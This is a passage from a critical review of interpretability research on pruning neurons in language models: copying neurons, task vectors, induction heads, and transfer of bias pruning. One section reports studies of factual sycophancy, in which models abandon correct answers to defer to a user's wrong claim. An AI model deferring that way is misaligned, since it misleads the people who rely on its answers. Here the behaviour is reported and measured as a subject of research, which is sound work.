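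Pruning still helps after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. It improved OPT-1.3B by 7.3 points and its instruction-tuned version by 6.8, averaged over one to four shots on the five linguistic tasks (own calculation). Ali and colleagues infer that the copying tendency is inherent in the architecture. One pair of models is too little evidence for this, especially since instruction tuning starts from the base model and may leave whatever causes copying in place. Liu found that the prompt's format can matter more. The accuracy of instruction-tuned models dropped by 52 to 87 points with plain prompts when all the demonstrations carried the wrong label. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct dropped by 18 points when prompted in the chat format it was trained for, though the format's effect differed between model families.

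### Costs to other abilities

Ali and colleagues describe the method in the abstract of the published paper as "maintaining or even improving the model's general capabilities". Most of their measurements support the claim that it maintains these capabilities, with one large exception.

The exception is the perplexity of Llama 3 8B. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A value of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, pruning raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity by 12.25 percent, from 5.184 to 5.819. The increase was below 1.5 percent in each of the other nine models listed, and only 0.1 percent in Llama 2 7B.

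Ali and colleagues report the 12.25 percent figure but still call the overall result "minimal degradation", a description that doesn't fit Llama 3 8B. The typical probability this model assigns to the correct next token falls from 19.3 to 17.2 percent (own calculation, using the geometric mean), a substantial loss from removing at most a tenth of one layer in one block. Llama 3 8B also has the least to gain from pruning on the word-form tasks.

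The number may be a misprint. If two digits were swapped and the true value were 5.189, the increase would be 0.1 percent, the same as in Llama 2. The percentage in the text matches the printed value, but it may have been calculated from the misprint. Repeating the measurement could settle the question, but the paper doesn't list which block was pruned or at what rate.

Llama 3 8B shows no comparable damage on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in each of four subject groups, and that of Llama 2 7B by less than 0.1. It is hard to tell from the smaller models' scores whether they lost knowledge, because they score between 21 and 27 percent whether pruned or not, and guessing among four options yields 25 percent. Ali and colleagues point to a gain of 2.1 points for GPT2-Small in one subject group but don't mention its loss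 of 2.5 points in another, and both changes are probably noise.

Suppressing copying might also make a model worse at finding and repeating facts from a long document. Ali, Wolf and Titov tested this with the retrieval tasks of RULER, a benchmark in which pieces of information are hidden in long texts. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 98.4 percent before pruning and 98.2 percent after. The drop grew with text length, from zero at 4,000 tokens to half a point at 128,000 (92.6 to 92.1 percent). In a simpler test, they hid one sentence in a collection of essays and asked Llama 2 7B to find it. The pruned and unpruned versions did about equally well, and both failed almost completely once the text was longer than about 4,700 tokens.

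AlpacaEval 2 tests open-ended answers by having a stronger model compare them with a reference model's answers. Ali and colleagues used only half of the test set to save computation. After pruning, Llama 2's win rate rose from 2.69 to 3.21 percent, or from 4.84 to 5.26 percent when corrected for answer length. They note that the unpruned model's win rate on the full test set is 5.0 percent. The gap between this and its 2.69 percent on their half is much larger than the gain from pruning, so the gain is not evidence of improvement. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the two versions' answers directly, it chose the pruned model's in 51.49 percent of cases, which is close to a tie.

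### Untested models

Ali and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from testing models with more than 8 billion parameters. They say the method still needs to be validated on state-of-the-art models with more than 100 billion. As of December 2026, it appears that no other group has published a replication and that no one has tested the method on a larger model. In their 2025 follow-up, Ali and colleagues pruned newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. But they used a different score and chose the neurons separately for each task, so the study doesn't show whether pruning neurons found by vowel counting would help these models on other tasks.

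The results so far give little reason to expect large gains in bigger models. On the 18 tasks, the larger GPT-2 model gained 4.5 points and the smaller one 6.8, while the larger Bloom model gained 3.2 and the smaller one 4.4. The pattern is less regular in OPT, where the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained the most on average (5.7 points) and the 2.7-billion one the least (3.9; own calculations). More capable models also make fewer mistakes on such simple tasks, which leaves less to correct. A fairer test of a large model would use tasks that it still gets wrong by repeating an example's answer. Liu's misleading labels cause such errors most reliably when all the demonstrations have the same label. With seven of eight demonstrations labeled "cat", Qwen3-8B still recognized 42 percent of the dogs, but with all eight it recognized none.

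## What the pruned neurons do, and what later pruning studies show

Ali and colleagues propose that the pruned neurons act as a shortcut, leading the model under uncertainty to copy an answer from the prompt instead of working out the rule. Better accuracy after pruning doesn't show what the neurons were doing, so the researchers looked for signs of this shortcut in the models' task vectors and induction heads.

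### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). At each position in the text, every block of a model produces an activation, a list of numbers that the next block takes as input. The experimenter extracts a task vector by running the model on a prompt such as "dog → dogs, car → cars, lamp →" and recording the activation at the last arrow, after one of the middle blocks. They then test the vector by giving the model a new word without demonstrations, "tree →", and replacing the activation at the arrow with the recorded one. If the model continues with "trees", the vector has carried the task from one prompt to the other.

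Ali and colleagues compared vectors from pruned and unpruned models, using one to four demonstrations. They tested OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M on plurals and capital cities, and GPT2-Small and Bloom-1.1B on antonyms and the next letter. They report that vectors from the pruned models gave higher accuracy, but they show the results only as graphs. They infer from the higher accuracy that the pruned neurons had been interfering with the model's recognition of the task.

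The test rules out the model looking back at a demonstrated answer and copying it, because the new prompt contains no demonstrated answers. The vector may still carry traces of one, because the activation at the arrow already combines information from the demonstrations. Pruning could improve the vector by removing traces of "dogs" and "cars" or by making the rule clearer, and either would fit the idea of a shortcut.

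The result has another possible explanation. Pruning also raised ordinary few-shot accuracy on these tasks in most cases, and a model that does a task better for any reason will probably produce a better vector for it. A useful control would be a model whose accuracy had improved by other means, such as a task description.

It is also unclear whether the vectors themselves improved. An activation depends only on the blocks before it, and in OPT-2.7B the pruned block is number 19 of 32. If Ali and colleagues took the vector from an earlier point, pruning can't have changed it, and any gain must have come from the model that received it. They don't say where they took the vectors or whether the receiving model was the pruned one. Inserting vectors from the pruned and unpruned models into the same unpruned model would show whether the vectors improved.

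### Induction heads

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which separately moves information between positions. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it, which makes such heads a plausible cause of copying errors. In the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", the last arrow has two earlier occurrences, followed by 2 and 5, so a head that did only this would promote those two demonstrated answers.

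Ali and colleagues ranked the heads of two Llama models with a method from Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They took the 2 percent with the strongest induction behavior and, as a control, the 2 percent with the weakest. For each head, they scaled its activation from 0 to 1 and used integrated gradients to attribute the model's output to it. These are the average attributions on 100 prompts from the linguistic tasks:

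| Model | Strongest 2%, before → after pruning | Weakest 2%, before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.121 → 0.129 | 0.110 → 0.113 |
| Llama 3 | 0.162 → 0.171 | 0.145 → 0.145 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that pruning suppresses neurons that bias the model toward "unconditional copying", and doesn't target the induction heads. The figures give some support to the claim about induction heads. The attribution to these heads rose by about 6 percent after pruning, but it should have fallen if the pruned neurons had been passing on what the heads copy. The figures provide little evidence about unconditional copying. A head's attribution is roughly the change in the output when the head goes from off to on, and it can grow just because the model has become more confident in its answer.

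The strongest induction heads also receive only 10 to 12 percent more attribution than the weakest (own calculation), so the measure barely separates the two groups. Pruning left the weakest heads' attribution unchanged only in Llama 3, although Ali and colleagues describe these heads as unchanged. In Llama 2, it rose by 0.003, compared with 0.008 for the strongest heads. A test of copying would use prompts on which the model copies, and measure how much each head contributes to the gap between the copied and the correct answer.

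### Neurons that favor a false rule

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, looked for neurons behind a related failure, in which the examples in the prompt teach a false rule. In one prompt, a user presents their own theory that force is mass times final velocity divided by time, with three examples that follow it. The prompt then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that accelerates from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds. The right answer is 8 newtons, but the false rule gives 24.

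Ali and colleagues want pruning to encourage pattern recognition. A model that answers 24 has recognized the pattern but applied it where it doesn't hold. This is not a copying error, because the demonstrated answers are 6, 6 and 35.

In Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without demonstrations for 486 false theories. They searched for feed-forward neurons that were more active with demonstrations and whose output directly favored the false answer. The highest-ranked neurons were in layers 33 to 35, the model's last three. For 209 other theories, they then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the same prompt without demonstrations. This is gentler than pruning, because each neuron is given a value that it takes on a very similar prompt.

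Replacing the activations of the top 50 neurons raised the odds of the correct answer against the false one by only about 7 percent, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers changed them by at most 2 percent (own calculations from the printed averages). Removing the demonstrations from the prompt had a far larger effect, raising the correct answer's share of all responses that matched either answer by 30 percentage points, averaged over the Qwen3 models. The selected neurons therefore seem to account for little of the demonstrations' influence.

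The location of these neurons doesn't show where copying neurons are. Li and colleagues searched only the last 12 of the 36 layers, so they could not have found any in the first block, the block that Ali and colleagues' search selected in half of the models they list.

### Pruning the neurons behind the top answer

In their 2025 follow-up, Ali and colleagues used a similar method to improve accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, with no demonstrations in the prompt. They attributed the model's highest output score, that of its preferred answer, to individual neurons and averaged each neuron's attribution over ten questions from the task. They then pruned the neurons with the highest averages in one layer at a time, at rates from 5 to 40 percent, and kept the layer and rate that gave the highest accuracy on the same ten questions.

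This attribution target was the weaker variant in the copying paper. But the prediction shift needs demonstrated answers, so it isn't available here. These are the accuracies in percent before and after pruning:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 59.34 → 61.03 | 66.68 → 69.64 | 65.66 → 70.45 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.54 → 66.78 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 70.17 → 74.59 |
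| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 88.87 → 92.14 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 87.61 → 90.36 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five labels) | 48.83 → 50.70 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 42.53 → 52.85 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 75.19 → 82.35 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 82.04 → 84.43 |
| Balanced COPA (causes and effects) | 88.80 → 95.20 | 93.20 → 95.40 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

The average gain is 3.6 points (own calculation). Random pruning changed these models' accuracy by at most 0.04 points, but it lowered Llama 2's score on Balanced COPA from 70.80 to 66.00.

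The method scores neurons without annotated labels, but it needs the correct answers to the ten questions to measure accuracy when choosing the layer and pruning rate. Ali and colleagues' claim that the method works without labels is therefore true only of the scoring.

Ten questions are also very few for choosing a setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, the search compares 256 settings (32 layers times 8 rates). If all of them had the unpruned model's accuracy on SST-2, about 80 would be expected to get all ten questions right (own calculation). The search can rule out settings that do serious damage, but it can't reliably find the best one.

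The improvement on BoolQ doesn't depend on a particular set of questions or an exact pruning rate. With five different sets of ten questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.93 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. At pruning rates from 10 to 35 percent, its accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 82.3 percent.

Another experiment suggests that much of the improvement comes from the attribution. Ali and colleagues repeated the procedure with questions that Llama 3.1 8B already answered correctly. If they also used these questions to search for the best setting, the search could not have detected any improvement, because the model's score on them was already perfect. Accuracy on BoolQ still rose to 85.25 percent, higher than with randomly chosen questions. With questions that the model had answered wrongly, it rose only to 79.81 percent, and accuracy on SST-2 fell slightly below that of the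 unpruned model.

A high score shows only that a neuron supports the model's preferred answer, whether right or wrong. Ali and colleagues note that removing such neurons hurts performance in some layers. They attribute the gains from pruning to removing mechanisms that rely on misleading, domain-specific patterns. A simpler possibility is that some of these neurons push the model toward a default answer, such as "no", and that pruning them makes it choose labels more evenly. Accuracy figures for each label would help distinguish the two explanations.

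There is some doubt about the role of the search because Ali and colleagues, as in the copying paper, don't say whether random pruning got its own search. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the randomly pruned model has the same accuracy as the unpruned one to two decimal places. This is surprising if random pruning removed at least 5 percent of a layer, which would normally make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

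In the follow-up, scoring all 458,752 neurons of the chosen type in Llama 3.1 8B took 4.68 seconds per question. Scaling the neurons one at a time would take longer, so the programs for both papers probably scale many together.

### Less deference, but fewer accepted corrections

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) tested whether pruning an unwanted behavior also weakens a useful one. The unwanted behavior is factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user favors a wrong one or doubts the right one. The researchers removed 1,000 individual weights, out of billions, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

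Shapira and colleagues score each weight w by `−w · ∂ℓ/∂w`, averaged over 512 examples of sycophantic answers. The loss ℓ is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability, and the score estimates how much removing the weight would raise it. Unlike integrated gradients, the score uses the gradient only at the weight's trained value. Shapira and colleagues also score the weights on neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and they exclude those that matter most there. Neither of Ali and colleagues' methods includes this safeguard.

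Pruning reduced sycophancy beyond the examples used for scoring. On new questions, the share of correct answers that Llama gave up fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent. When the user challenged an answer Llama had already given, the share fell from 84.7 to 48.6 percent. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model changed neither figure. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2 points, and none fell by more than 4.

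The pruned models also responded less to sources that the prompt described as reliable, such as professors, textbooks and lookup tools. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning. A rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
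| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the effect of a reliable correction fell by 53 percent and the effect of a user's false claim by 35 percent. In Qwen, the drops were 25 and 42 percent (own calculations).

To see whether the two behaviors depend on the same weights, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39 percent in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen were also in the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 85 percent in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen, while selecting weights for factual recall gave about 1 percent. So the two behaviors share a substantial part of their weights, but far from all of them. The copying paper doesn't include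 a comparison like this for its proxy tasks.

Learning from demonstrations seems largely separate from this mechanism. Shapira and colleagues had the models classify film reviews and news articles with nonsense labels, whose meanings they could learn only from 8 or 12 demonstrations. Llama's accuracy went from 90 to 88 percent on the reviews and from 42 to 43 percent on the news. Qwen's rose by 6 and 4 points, but such changes may be due to chance, since each test had only 100 items.

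These results show that a model can lose a useful ability while its benchmark scores hardly change, and that finding the loss may take a test of a closely related behavior. They don't show that pruning copying neurons makes a model less likely to follow corrections. One behavior closely related to copying is repeating a demonstrated answer when it is correct, which the continent and religion tasks often require. Pruning didn't lower average accuracy on those tasks. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the pruned models still use a fact in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training.

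Shapira and colleagues suggest that separating sycophancy from useful updating will probably require further training. Li and colleagues tried this for false rules by training models on cases where a demonstrated rule applies and cases where it doesn't. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the ICLEval benchmark rose from 64.3 to 69.3 percent. Among responses that followed either reality or the false rule, the share giving the right answer rose from 20.5 to 43.3 percent. In Qwen3-4B, only the ICLEval score improved. Training Llama only to follow demonstrations raised its ICLEval score to 68.0 percent but reduced the share of right answers to 4.3 percent.

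### Transfer between contexts

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested whether pruning neurons found in one context reduces racial bias in another. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much a buyer should offer for a product, varying only the seller's name. The model suggested higher prices when the name was typical of white Americans than when it was typical of Black Americans.

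Ma and colleagues scored neurons by multiplying their activations by their weights, without gradients. They pruned the neurons that scored in the top 40 percent for prompts with Black-associated names but not in the top 35 percent for prompts with white-associated names. The table shows the average price gap over ten products, in standard deviations. A negative number means lower offers to sellers with Black-associated names.

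| Prompts used to choose the neurons | Price gap |
|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Pruning neurons chosen for the same product removed the bias almost completely, while pruning neurons chosen in other contexts reduced it by only 37 percent (own calculation). Part of the difference may be due to the number of neurons pruned. When Ma and colleagues used several prompts, they pruned only the neurons selected on every prompt, which left fewer to remove.

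The overlap between the neurons selected for purchases and for other contexts was also low, at 12 to 16 percent. Ma and colleagues' thresholds always select at least 5 percent of the neurons, so chance alone would produce an overlap of at least 5 percent (own calculation). They conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context.

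Pruning may transfer better for copying because repeating an answer is much the same operation whatever the answer is, whereas a racial price gap depends on what the model associates with names in a particular setting. But the two papers measure transfer differently. Ma and colleagues compare general pruning with pruning tailored to the prompt, which shows how much improvement was possible. Ali and colleagues compare their pruned models only with unpruned ones, so pruning the neurons found by vowel counting might give most of the possible gain on another task or only a small part of it.

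The closest comparison is Llama 2's accuracy on SST-2. In the follow-up, Ali and colleagues raised it from 88.6 to 93.5 percent by pruning neurons chosen on SST-2 itself. When the neurons were chosen on vowel counting and the prompt included two demonstrations, the gain was only 1.7 points. The follow-up used the chat version of the model, a different score and no demonstrations, so this is only a hint that pruning tailored to the task can achieve more.
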